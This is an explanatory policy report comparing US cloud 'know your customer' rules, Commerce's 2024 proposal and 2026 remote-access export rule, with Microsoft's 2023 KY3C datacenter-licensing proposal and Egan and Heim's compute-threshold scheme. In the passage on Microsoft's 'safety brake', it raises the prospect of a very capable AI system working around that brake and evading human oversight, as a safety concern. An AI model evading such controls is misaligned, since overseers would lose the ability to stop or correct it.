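# Microsoft's "know your customer" proposal for AI datacenters, and how cloud and AI companies answered the US rule

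## What would the US government require cloud companies to know about their customers?

"Know your customer" (KYC) is a duty, taken from banking, to verify who a customer is, judge the risk they pose and watch for suspicious activity. Since 2021 US officials have tried to extend a version of it to cloud computing, the business of renting out computers over the internet. They worry that foreign hackers, and more recently foreign AI developers, can rent American computing power without anyone verifying who they are. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it as of March 2025. In November 2026 the department put a different rule into force, which works through export licenses for AI chips. Microsoft, one of the largest cloud companies, had published its own, broader proposal, KY3C, in May 2023.

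### What a bank knows and what a cloud provider knows

When someone opens an account at a US bank, the bank collects a name, an address, a date of birth and an identification number, and verifies the person's identity. If the customer is a company, the bank also identifies the people who control it or own at least 25 percent of it. The bank then works out what the account is for and uses this to build a risk profile. For example, a shell company with no visible business that wires money abroad is riskier than a corner shop that deposits the same sums in cash every evening. The bank monitors transactions against that profile and reports suspicious ones to the Treasury.

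Monitoring of this kind works because a bank can see the amount, sender and recipient of a payment. Cloud providers see less of what their customers do. The service at issue is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the provider rents out processing, storage or networks and owns and maintains the machines, while the customer chooses the operating system and programs. Because the provider has to bill for this, it knows who pays, which chips the customer reserved and for how many hours. If a customer keeps several thousand AI chips busy for two months, the provider can guess that the chips are training a large model. But it does not ordinarily inspect what runs on the rented machines, so it does not know what the model is, what data it learns from or what it is for. It also may not know who the work is for, because the paying customer can be a reseller or a front.

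### From hacking to AI training

On January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which addressed hacking by directing the Commerce Department to propose regulations that would make US cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the proposed rule from the department's export-control arm, the Bureau of Industry and Security, describes how foreign attackers rent US servers, use them to steal data or spy, and move to new ones before investigators can trace them. Some attackers rent through foreign resellers, which may keep no record of their customers' identities.

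Commerce asked for public comment on September 24, 2021, and received 21 replies. Commenters generally supported identity checks, but some predicted that capable attackers would get around them, and most worried about cost. They also said that providers didn't all collect the same data from new customers, but typically asked for an email address and a payment method.

President Biden added AI requirements in Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, directing Commerce to make providers report foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Providers would also have to ensure that their foreign resellers check identities. Commerce combined the two orders in the proposed rule it published on January 29, 2024, with comments due by April 29.

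### Whom the 2024 proposed rule would bind

The proposal covers any US person who offers IaaS, and it defines the service broadly to include free trials, virtual servers, whole machines rented to one customer, content delivery networks and proxy services. It excludes domain name registration because the registrar supplies no computing resource. US companies that resell another provider's capacity also count as providers, but they may agree with that provider to use its procedures. The proposal excludes foreign subsidiaries of US companies, as commenters had asked in 2021.

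Commerce was unsure how many businesses the rule would cover, and estimated between about 25 and 1,837. The low figure counts only direct providers. The high figure adds every telecommunications reseller in the country, though Commerce conceded that most of them probably do not resell IaaS.

A US provider could work only with foreign resellers that check customers' identities to the same standard. If the Commerce Department asked for a reseller's written procedures, the provider would have to supply them within ten days. If there was evidence that a reseller was not running the checks, or evidence of malicious activity, the provider would have 30 days to end the relationship.

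### What a provider would collect and verify

Each provider would have to write and run a customer identification program (CIP). The program would collect at least the customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers, and the internet protocol (IP) addresses from which the customer uses or administers the account. After commenters objected, Commerce left out national identification numbers, which it judged unduly burdensome and unnecessary.

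Providers would collect these data from every customer, since they cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking them all, but would verify only the foreign ones. Each provider could largely choose how to verify customers, using documents, other methods or both, so long as its procedures reflect its own assessment of risk and let it form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer is. In its program, the provider would also have to set out what happens when verification fails, including whether it refuses the account, monitors it more closely in the meantime or closes it, and how a legitimate customer who fails the check can get redress.

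If the customer is a company, the provider would also identify its beneficial owners, meaning individuals who exercise substantial control over the company or own at least 25 percent of it. Banks apply a similar test. This matters most for American front companies. An account in a US company's name would need no verification at first, but adding a foreign beneficial owner or reselling part of the account to a foreigner would make verification necessary.

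Providers would keep the records for two years after a customer last used or closed the account. Once a year they would certify to Commerce that they had updated their programs for new services and threats, and state how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer. The customer files would stay with the provider, and law enforcement could seek them if an account came under suspicion. Breaking the rules could bring civil penalties, or criminal ones if the violation was deliberate.

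These requirements resemble the account-opening stage of banking KYC much more than the monitoring stage. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked whether providers should have to report "red flags" (signs of possible malicious activity), but did not propose a general duty to do so. The 2021 objection about capable attackers also still seems largely valid. Email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses are easy to obtain under a false name, so the rule's effectiveness would depend heavily on how thoroughly each provider chose to check its customers.

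### Reporting foreign AI training

The proposal would also require a provider to tell the Commerce Department when it knows that its dealings with a foreign customer could let that customer train a "large AI model" of a kind that might help with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers would send equivalent reports through the US provider.

The definition of such a model has two parts. The model must meet the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model", Executive Order 14110's term for a powerful general-purpose model with dangerous potential, or have other technical parameters of concern. It must also have capabilities that could aid or automate some aspect of a cyberattack. The proposal's examples include finding software vulnerabilities, selecting targets, social engineering and spreading disinformation. Commerce would publish the technical conditions later, possibly including a threshold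 for training compute, and revise them as the technology changed. Until then, the interim conditions in Executive Order 14110 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster in one datacenter capable of 10^20 operations per second.

The report would have to include only the customer's identifying details and the existence of a training run. It would not have to cover the training data, the model's purpose or the results of any safety test. Commerce asked what else the report should include.

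A harder problem is how a provider would know about the run. "Knowledge" in the proposal includes awareness that something is highly probable, which officials may infer from conscious disregard or willful avoidance of the facts. So a provider that saw one customer fill an enormous cluster for months could not avoid the duty by declining to ask. But a provider could not tell from chip-hours alone whether a customer was training one large model, training several small ones, or running a scientific simulation. Commerce recognised at least part of this difficulty, since it asked for red flags that could create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a covered model.

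### Cutting customers off, and the exemption

Under Executive Order 13984, the Secretary of Commerce could also impose "special measures" beyond customer identification. The Secretary could bar or restrict accounts for customers in a foreign jurisdiction where a significant number of people use US IaaS, or offer it to others, for malicious cyber activity. The Secretary could do the same to a foreign person or company with a pattern of such conduct. Before imposing a measure, the Secretary would have to investigate, consult other departments and weigh the effects on US providers and legitimate business. The measure would take effect 30 days after publication. Some commenters had warned in 2021 that the threat of such measures alone would push foreign customers to non-American clouds.

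Providers could avoid the customer identification program (CIP) requirements by running an abuse deterrence program (ADP). A provider would describe its program in writing. The Secretary of Commerce would then decide whether it met security best practices, after consulting the heads of the defense, justice and homeland security departments and the director of national intelligence. Exemptions could cover a whole provider, a type of account or a particular foreign reseller. Commerce had not settled on the best practices. It suggested better logging of system and network events and asked for other ideas.

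The ADP route relies on catching abuse rather than identifying every customer. A provider that does this well would be exempt from the CIP's identification requirements, but Commerce did not extend the exemption to the AI training reports.

### What became of the proposal

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. The AI training reports and the duty to police foreign resellers' checks both came from that order, so they lost their mandate. He did not revoke his own Executive Order 13984 that day, so the customer identification half of the proposal kept its mandate. A regulatory tracker still listed the proposal as not final in March 2025, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version since. It is unclear whether the department has formally withdrawn the proposal.

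### The 2026 remote-access rule

Commerce used export controls to return to the question of who uses American computing power. These controls require a government license before certain goods leave the country, including advanced AI chips going to China. Since November 2023, the requirement has also covered chips going to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains.

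The limits on buying chips did not apply to renting them. The law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export rules. The bureau reaffirmed that view in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips for an office in Malaysia could therefore still rent the same chips from a Malaysian datacenter.

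The Bureau of Industry and Security first addressed remote use through license conditions. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, requires the company receiving certain advanced chips to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from reaching them remotely. The applicant must also list remote users that are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent company is in one of them.

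The 2026 remote-access rule goes further. Commerce issued the 132-page rule without prior notice and comment, according to Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, with comments open until January 19, 2027.

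The rule requires a license for anyone who exports advanced chips, or moves them between foreign locations, with "knowledge" that they are destined for a datacenter that will give certain companies access to a "significant volume of computing power", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group of more than 20 that includes China. Officials decide each application case by case. The access can be direct or indirect, so using a reseller does not avoid the requirement. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use, are exempt.

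Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as more than 12,000,000 of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), at one datacenter or across several linked ones that work as a unit. TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. At 16-bit precision that is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, less than a hundredth of the cluster size in Executive Order 14110's stopgap. A cluster at the 2026 threshold would need more than four years at full speed to perform 10^26 operations. The 2026 rule therefore covers far smaller customers than the AI training reports probably would have, which fits the rule's focus on running advanced models as well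 as training them.

If a datacenter starts supplying significant compute to a covered company after the original export, its owner or operator needs a license for that change of use, even if that owner or operator had no part in the export. Datacenters that had such customers before the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

The Bureau of Industry and Security expects datacenters, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including tracing direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone in the covered countries. The rule's summary sets no minimum list of customer data like that of a customer identification program (CIP). But export law defines "knowledge" much as the 2024 proposal did, so a company that avoids asking about a customer's parent company takes a legal risk.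 Operators must also add up how much compute covered customers use. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider serving these customers from separate facilities.

Under the 2024 proposal, a provider that had verified a Chinese customer's identity could have served it without permission, unless the Secretary had imposed a special measure. Under the 2026 rule, identifying the customer only establishes that the provider needs an export license, which the government may refuse. The proposal's identification duty would also have covered every foreign customer, even one renting a single cheap server, whereas the license requirement covers large amounts of AI compute for companies from particular countries.

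The 2026 rule and the 2024 proposal also cover different datacenters. The 2026 rule applies to foreign-owned datacenters abroad that use covered chips, and the 2024 proposal would not have covered most of these datacenters. But the 2026 rule applies only when a chip is exported, or transferred outside the United States. It does not obviously cover a chip that is installed in a Virginia datacenter and stays there, even if a company in Shanghai rents it. The 2024 proposal would have required the provider to verify that company's identity.

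## What did Microsoft propose in 2023?

Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, introduced the proposal on May 25, 2023 in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (the Blueprint). It included three duties that Microsoft calls KY3C: to know one's cloud, one's customers and one's content. Microsoft also asked for a new government agency that would license the most powerful AI models, as OpenAI's chief executive had urged a week earlier, as well as the datacenters they run on. The Commerce Department aimed both of its rules at foreign customers, but Microsoft's proposal would have covered American customers too, because its duties depended on how powerful an AI model is and what people use it for.

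### Which parts of AI the law would cover

Engineers often describe software as a "stack" of layers, each depending on the ones below. Microsoft's stack for AI has five layers. The top layer is applications such as ChatGPT. They send requests to a model through the second layer, an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. The third layer is the model itself, such as GPT-4. The fourth is software that speeds up training and use, and the fifth is the AI datacenter, with large clusters of specialized chips.

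Microsoft wanted legal duties at three of these layers: applications, models and infrastructure. It thought existing law was mostly enough for applications. For example, a bank may not discriminate by race when it grants mortgages, even if it uses AI to make the decision.

Microsoft wanted new licenses for models, but only for "highly capable AI models", the small number at the frontier of ability. A developer would notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous capabilities, and have both its own staff and outside experts test it. The developer would keep monitoring the model after release.

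Microsoft argued that regulators could not enforce such licenses without also licensing the datacenters, which it called "an effective control point". Frontier models need enormous computing power, specialized chips and skilled engineering, and few places have all three. The supercomputer Microsoft built for OpenAI near Des Moines, Iowa, had more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips and ranked among the world's top five when it opened in 2020. A regulator can inspect a few dozen sites like that much more easily than watch everyone who writes AI software.

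Licensing datacenters gives less control over a model once it has been trained. In the Blueprint, Microsoft acknowledged that running a model takes less specialized infrastructure than training it, and that it is "trivial" to move a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, from one country to another. Someone who stole the weights could therefore run the model in an unlicensed datacenter abroad. Licensing would work only if datacenters guarded the weights well and other countries adopted similar rules, which is partly why Microsoft asked for international cooperation.

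### The three duties of KY3C

"Know your cloud" would require developers of highly capable models to use a licensed datacenter, either by renting from a licensed vendor or by building their own and getting a license for it. The customer would have to check the supplier, which is the reverse of banking KYC.

"Know your customer" is closer to the original banking requirement. The company that deals directly with the customer would be responsible for it, whether that is the model's developer, the seller of an application or the cloud operator. It would apply only in some situations, "such as for scenarios that involve sensitive uses", while Commerce's 2024 proposal covered every account.

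"Know your content" is a duty to tell the public when AI has made a video, image or audio recording, or has altered an original in certain ways. Microsoft said it would do this for its own image tools by attaching signed data about a file's origin, using a standard from a coalition that includes Adobe and the BBC. The duty protects the audience from deception. It has little to do with datacenters, and a company could fulfil it without knowing anything about its customers.

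### What a datacenter operator would have to do

To get a license, an operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and "safety architecture", and perhaps show that it complies with export controls. To keep the license, it would take on further duties:

- It would protect highly capable models from attack, and exchange information about threats with the model's developer and the regulator.
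- It would check the customers who access a model for sensitive uses.
- It would help the regulator confirm that developers had the right licenses. One way, Microsoft suggested, was to report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run.
- It would help enforce export controls on chips and models.
- It would keep a "safety brake" for AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as a power grid.

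Microsoft compared the safety brake to the elevator brake that Elisha Otis demonstrated in 1854, which caught the car after he cut its cable. If a utility let AI manage its grid and the utility's own off switch failed, the datacenter operator could still intervene. Microsoft recognized that a very capable AI system might work around the brake, but said outside testers had found GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude unable to evade human oversight. That finding applied only to the models of early 2023, and Microsoft agreed that testing had to continue.

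Microsoft worded some of these duties much more firmly than others. It said operators "should" know their customers in sensitive uses, but called reporting training runs "one possible approach" and said only that operators "could" help with export controls. Commerce later took up both tentative ideas, in the training reports it proposed in 2024 and the remote-access rule of 2026.

### What Microsoft left open

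Microsoft suggested deciding which models need a license first by the computing power used in training, which regulators can measure, and soon by a test of what the model can do. It did not say how capable a model would have to be. Computing power is an imperfect guide because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less of it. As an example of the problem, Smith told senators that September that an academic might build a small open-source model that needs few chips and does only four things well, but could help someone create a dangerous virus.

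The Blueprint also does not define "sensitive uses" in the law. Microsoft has an internal review program called Sensitive Uses, which had handled more than 600 cases since July 2019. A project needs review if the use or foreseeable misuse of an AI system could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, risk significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. After one review, Microsoft declined to supply a California police department with real-time facial recognition for body cameras.

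The program also led to a policy requiring customers for some AI services to apply, state their intended use and fit one of Microsoft's approved uses. This is a form of customer check, though it concerns purposes more than identities. But Microsoft did not propose its internal test as the legal one, and the test would fit the government's concerns poorly because it covers harm to individuals and does not obviously cover a foreign company training a large model or a spy stealing trade secrets.

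It is also unclear who would hold the customer data. Suppose a hospital buys a program for sorting emergency patients from a start-up, and the program sends its requests to GPT-4 on Microsoft's cloud. The foreword of the Blueprint gives the duty to know the customer to the company with the direct relationship, so the start-up would have to know the hospital. The later chapter on licensing gives the duty to the cloud operator, Microsoft, which might see only the start-up's account. Microsoft said this needed more thought. In June 2023, it announced an AI Assurance Program for business customers. The program seemed to borrow identity checks from financial services, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Outlines AI Commitments to Customers*, but Microsoft had not yet described how it would work.

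The Blueprint doesn't make entirely clear which datacenters would need a license. Its chart of the regulatory scheme shows licenses for "training and deployment" of powerful models, while the main text refers to datacenters used for "testing or deployment". Read literally, the main text would exempt a datacenter that only trains models. This is probably a slip, since other passages refer to datacenters where developers build models, and reports of large training runs would make little sense if training sites were exempt. But a legislator would have to settle the point, because a customer's use of computing power is largest and easiest to notice during training.

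### What Smith told the Senate

Smith returned to KY3C on September 12, 2023, when he testified before a Senate subcommittee about a plan by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley to license high-risk AI. In his written testimony, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (Smith, 2023), he supported the plan and added two things to the Blueprint's account of customer checks.

The first was detecting abuse. Smith said large cloud providers already use "digital indicators" and machine learning to look for attackers, disable their accounts and judge whether a new account is likely to be fraudulent. This approach looks at how an account behaves, so it can catch a criminal who has given a convincing false name. The abuse deterrence programs in Commerce's 2024 proposal rely on the same idea.

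Smith also wrote that lawmakers would have to weigh the benefits of customer checks for national security and crime prevention against privacy, freedom of expression and other rights. He thought they could do so by regulating only the riskiest uses. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor who testified beside him, was more worried. He told the senators that trying to track the whole chain of AI would require surveillance on an unprecedented scale and would still fail, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), the transcript of the hearing.

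The testimony is not entirely consistent about how strict the customer checks should be. In his section on KY3C, Smith wrote that it "might be appropriate" to require them of cloud operators in high-risk or sensitive cases. Later he wrote that a datacenter license would include a know-your-customer requirement, to stop operators from unknowingly running AI applications for criminals. The later version requires more than verifying a customer's name, since an operator can know who a customer is without knowing what the customer's application does.

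At the hearing, Senator Jon Ossoff asked whether developers would need a license to train a model, to sell it or to use it. Smith answered that it should mostly be a license to deploy, and compared it to the certificate an aircraft maker needs before an airline can fly a new plane. Developers might also have to tell a regulator when a training run began and ended. This is lighter than the Blueprint's proposal, which referred to licenses "to develop or deploy" a model.

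Smith also suggested export controls that would treat chips, cloud services and models together. He said the government might let Nvidia ship chips to a country it had some qualms about if they went to a licensed datacenter run by a trusted company that checked its customers and ruled out certain uses. The KYC conditions that Commerce attached to some chip exports in January 2026 follow similar logic.

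After the hearing, Hawley sent Smith seven written questions about Microsoft's business in China, access to Americans' personal data and the minimum age for its Bing chatbot. The answers in Microsoft (2023) therefore don't clarify KY3C or licensing, but two of them bear on customer checks. Microsoft wrote that methods for confirming a user's age involve trade-offs between accuracy and privacy. In August 2023 it had started a small Xbox trial that matched adults' selfies to their government identity documents, and it said more research was needed to ensure such checks are safe and protect privacy. It also said that another company runs the datacenters in China that use Microsoft's cloud technology, and handles subscriptions and billing. Under KY3C, the duty to know the customers would presumably fall to that company.

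### How Egan and Heim turned the idea into a scheme

In October 2023, Egan and Heim published *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, which filled in many of the details that Microsoft had left out. They proposed that US companies renting out AI computing power should investigate any customer who uses more than a set amount of it. They suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4 and Claude 2, the leading models of the time, which would affect only a handful of customers. The government would review the threshold regularly, and might lower it if training became more efficient or raise it if society became better able to cope with AI.

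Their threshold is a total number of operations, which a provider can estimate from its own billing records. It multiplies the number of chips by their speed, by the share of that speed the customer really achieves, and by the time in seconds. For example, suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 40 percent of that speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is:

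10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations

The bill would show 21.6 million chip-hours and the type of chip, which gives the speed. The provider would have to guess the 40 percent, but a wrong guess would not change the total much. It would be about 2.3 × 10^25 operations at 30 percent and about 3.9 × 10^25 at 50 percent. Trial runs on the rented chips add more uncertainty. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer's total computing use can be two to four times what the final training run takes. Training the final model in this example might therefore have taken as little as 0.8 × 10^25 operations.

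The same customer would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 operations, the interim threshold that President Biden's executive order set later that month. Providers would therefore usually have time to act. Egan and Heim suggest issuing warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold and cutting off any customer who reaches it without having passed the checks. They also expect that large rentals will rarely surprise providers, because customers negotiate with a sales team before renting thousands of linked chips.

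The checks would be stricter than those Commerce proposed in 2024, which would have required much less information from vastly more customers. A provider would collect proof of incorporation, a list of directors, and the owners' birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers. It would ask what the computing power was for and check the customer's details against government registries. It would then report customers who fit a "high-risk" profile, for example because they were on a US sanctions list, would not explain where their money came from, or wanted far more computing power than the best current models need.

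Egan and Heim wanted to do this without letting providers look at customers' code or data. Some providers sell "confidential" computing that makes looking technically impossible. Without looking, a provider cannot easily verify a customer's stated purpose, since training a model and running one can both keep thousands of chips busy. Egan and Heim hoped that the customer's order, which specifies how the chips should be connected, would help distinguish the two uses.

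Customers could also split a job to stay under the threshold, as bank customers did when US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. In the example above, if a developer rented 5,000 chips from each of two providers, each provider would see only about 1.6 × 10^25 operations. The providers could catch this by comparing records, but antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share, so Egan and Heim asked the government for guidance. Developers prefer one large cluster with fast connections, though, because splitting a job makes training slower and harder.

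Egan and Heim's scheme and Microsoft's would cover different customers. A fraudster who rents a few chips to run an existing model would be far below Egan and Heim's threshold, but could fall under Microsoft's duty if the law counted fraud as a sensitive use. A little-known company training an enormous model for no stated purpose would have to pass Egan and Heim's checks. Microsoft's customer duty might not apply to it, but the company would need a license for the model, and its datacenter might have to report the training run.

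### Would licensing favor Microsoft?

Microsoft had a commercial interest in nearly every layer it wanted regulated. It ran datacenters, had invested in OpenAI, sold access to OpenAI's models and built applications on them. "Know your cloud" would have sent developers to licensed datacenters like Microsoft's. Microsoft also offered to help governments decide which models needed licenses and what the requirements should be. An obvious objection is that such rules would protect Microsoft and a few other large companies from smaller competitors.

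Microsoft replied in the Blueprint that a license holder need not be a giant cloud company. Operators of critical infrastructure and AI developers could qualify by building their own AI datacenters. Those who preferred to rent could choose among several vendors. Smith told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a license should not be so hard to get that only a few big companies could obtain one.

This shows that Microsoft did not want to reserve licenses for companies its own size, but the worry about cost remains. An operator has to pay for guarded buildings, security staff and a system for sharing threat information no matter how many customers it has. Microsoft did not estimate these costs or suggest lighter requirements for small operators.

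The objection seems fairly weak for frontier training, because anyone who can afford 10,000 advanced chips can probably afford the compliance work. Egan and Heim also expected their scheme to affect only a few providers, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Nvidia and Oracle. They were more concerned about regulatory capture, in which companies come to steer the regulator that oversees them. Government officials would know much less about the technology than the companies, so Egan and Heim recommended bringing in independent researchers and foreign regulators.

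The objection is stronger for critical infrastructure, where Microsoft's licensing requirement depends on what the AI controls rather than how much computing power was used to train it. A small utility that wanted AI to run its water network would have to get its own datacenter license or rent from a company that had one. The companies most likely to have one are Microsoft and its largest rivals.

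## Did Microsoft support the rule that Commerce proposed?

Microsoft supported the rule only in part. It favored some customer checks but asked the Commerce Department to cut back the ones in the 2024 proposed rule. In October 2021, about a year and a half before it published KY3C, Microsoft had objected to the idea behind that rule, identity checks on foreign cloud customers. KY3C and the Commerce rule would mostly have affected different customers, so Microsoft could support KY3C and oppose much of the rule without contradicting itself. It is less clear whether Microsoft still wants everything it asked for in 2023.

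### What Microsoft told Commerce

When Commerce sought comments on Executive Order 13984 in 2021, Microsoft and Google Cloud asked it to walk back the planned requirements, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Cloud service providers argue for ‘risk-based approach’ to prevent abuse*. They argued that their existing measures against abuse and intrusions already achieved what the government wanted. Microsoft also worried about relying on providers to verify national identity, given "the sophistication of malicious threat actors".

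This objection is reasonable, since a state-backed hacking group can use a stolen identity document or set up a front company, and a cloud provider has few ways to detect either. But identity checks could still be worthwhile even if all they did was stop less capable attackers or leave investigators a payment record to follow. Microsoft's alternative also has a weakness, since monitoring often catches an attacker only after suspicious activity has begun.

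Microsoft filed a second comment on April 29, 2024, the deadline for comments. In *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*, Friedman (2024) reported that the company wanted Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements". Providers would then collect only the data with the greatest potential value, presumably for catching abuse. It is unclear which items Microsoft wanted to drop, because the press summaries of its 2021 and 2024 filings give its main arguments but not a full list of its requests. Phone numbers and IP addresses are plausible candidates, because attackers can easily change them.

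Commerce received 522 comments on the proposal. Some commenters wanted it to drop the disclosure requirements entirely, while others wanted the rule to cover fewer products and providers, according to Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Microsoft's request for targeted checks was closer to the second position.

Commerce had also moved some way toward Microsoft's position since 2021. Its proposal left out national identification numbers and offered to exempt providers that ran an approved abuse deterrence program (ADP), which is close to what Microsoft said it was already doing. Microsoft may still have had good reason to worry, because a provider could not be sure of getting or keeping the exemption. The Institute for Security and Technology (2024), a think tank that saw promise in the ADP option, told Commerce it needed to specify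 the minimum elements of a program, allow time for good-faith efforts to build one, and provide due process before revoking an exemption. Without those assurances, a provider might pay for an ADP and then have to build a customer identification program (CIP) as well.

Shortly before Microsoft filed, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, had strongly criticized its security practices. In 2023, Chinese hackers had got into Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's emails through Microsoft's cloud, as The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry* recounts. Identity checks on people who rent servers would probably not have prevented this, because the weakness was in Microsoft's own security. But the intrusion made it harder to accept the company's 2021 argument that the government could rely on measures already in place.

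### How KY3C compares with the 2024 proposed rule

The table compares the proposals on six points. Microsoft's column includes the licensing scheme that accompanied KY3C because the customer checks were partly a condition of a datacenter's license.

| | Microsoft's 2023 proposal | Commerce's 2024 proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Whose customers?** | Customers of any nationality, including Americans | Foreign customers, although providers would collect data from everyone |
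| **Which services?** | Highly capable AI models, the AI datacenters behind them and some applications | Nearly all IaaS, including free trials and small virtual servers |
| **What triggers a check?** | A sensitive use, which Microsoft did not define in law | A foreign person opening an account, whatever the use |
| **What would companies report?** | Possibly any large training run | Foreign training of large models that could aid cyberattacks, plus a yearly certification of the CIP |
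| **Who needs a license?** | Developers of highly capable models and operators of AI datacenters | Nobody |
| **What could the government do?** | Refuse a license, or enforce its conditions | Penalize providers, and restrict accounts for particular foreigners or whole jurisdictions |

The two schemes overlap most on training runs. Microsoft's tentative suggestion was broader there, because it would have covered American developers and did not depend on whether a model could help with cyberattacks. Commerce's proposal was much broader for ordinary cloud accounts.

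The two proposals also differ in whom the government could act against. Under Microsoft's KY3C proposal, officials would mainly have controlled the companies that build and host powerful AI. Commerce's special measures would have let the department act against customers, and KY3C had no direct equivalent.

### Three customers under the three schemes

Suppose a student in Portugal rents a small server from an American cloud company to host a hobby website. Under KY3C, the company would not have to check her identity, because she is not using a powerful model or doing anything sensitive. Under the 2024 proposal, the company would have to collect her details and verify her identity, unless it had an approved ADP. The 2026 remote-access rule would not affect her.

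The Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, objected to checks this wide in *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024), saying they also threatened free speech and commerce online. But a hacker looking for an American base might rent the same server. KY3C would not require a check on the hacker either, unless the law counted hacking from an ordinary server as a sensitive use of AI. So Microsoft's proposal could not have replaced the customer identification rule for its original purpose. Microsoft would have relied on detecting the attack from the account's behavior.

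The second customer is a laboratory in California that rents tens of thousands of chips in Texas to train a frontier model. Microsoft's proposal would affect this customer most. The laboratory would need a license for the model, would have to notify a regulator before training, and could use only a licensed datacenter. The datacenter's operator would have to protect the model from attack and might have to report the training run.

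Under Commerce's proposal, the cloud provider would only have to collect the laboratory's details to establish that it was American. It would not ordinarily have to verify them or report the training. The 2026 rule would not apply, because the chips stay in the United States and the customer has no parent company in a restricted country. Neither Commerce rule does much to address the worry that a powerful model might be dangerous whoever builds it.

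Suppose the third customer is a subsidiary of a Shenzhen company and rents 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips from a Malaysian-owned datacenter. KY3C would probably not apply, since Microsoft was proposing American law. It might if Malaysia adopted a similar law, or if the United States made customer checks a condition of exporting the chips, as Smith suggested to senators in 2023. Even then, the duty to check the customer would depend on what the customer used the chips for.

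The 2024 proposal would not cover the datacenter either, unless it was reselling an American provider's service. If the subsidiary rented the chips directly from an American company, that provider would have to verify its identity and its beneficial owners, but could then serve it. A report on AI training would be very unlikely. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so at 40 percent of full speed the cluster would take about eight years to reach the interim threshold:

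10^26 ÷ (1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^8 seconds

Of the three rules, only the 2026 rule clearly covers this customer. The customer's chips total about 15.8 million in total processing performance (TPP), above the threshold of 12 million, so the datacenter would need a license to supply them. If the subsidiary rented only 700 chips, the total would be about 11 million and the datacenter would not need this license, provided it had no other customers from the restricted countries.

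Sending chips to the Malaysian operator would also require a separate license. The Bureau of Industry and Security now requires one for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the datacenter's customers are, because it considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Microsoft could therefore send chips to its own datacenter in Malaysia without this license, but a Malaysian competitor's chips would need one. Both companies would still need a license to rent 1,000 H100s to the subsidiary.

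Whether a "Chinese-owned" customer's remote access requires a license depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. If a Chinese investor held 30 percent of an independent company in Singapore, that stake alone would not seem to trigger the requirement, although the operator would have to look into it. Under the 2024 proposal, an American provider would have had to identify the investor but would not have needed permission to serve the company.

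### What Microsoft has said since

Microsoft adapted the Blueprint for other countries. In the edition for India, published later in 2023, Smith kept its five-point plan, including the safety brake and a legal framework based on the layers of AI technology. In the original, that framework included licensing and KY3C. Smith also wanted countries to recognize each other's AI safety certificates, as they do for aircraft. The UK edition, published around the time of Britain's AI safety summit that November, also has a five-point plan and a piece by Smith on AI governance. Microsoft evidently still supported the overall plan, but repeating its headings is weaker evidence that it still wanted the same licenses and customer checks.

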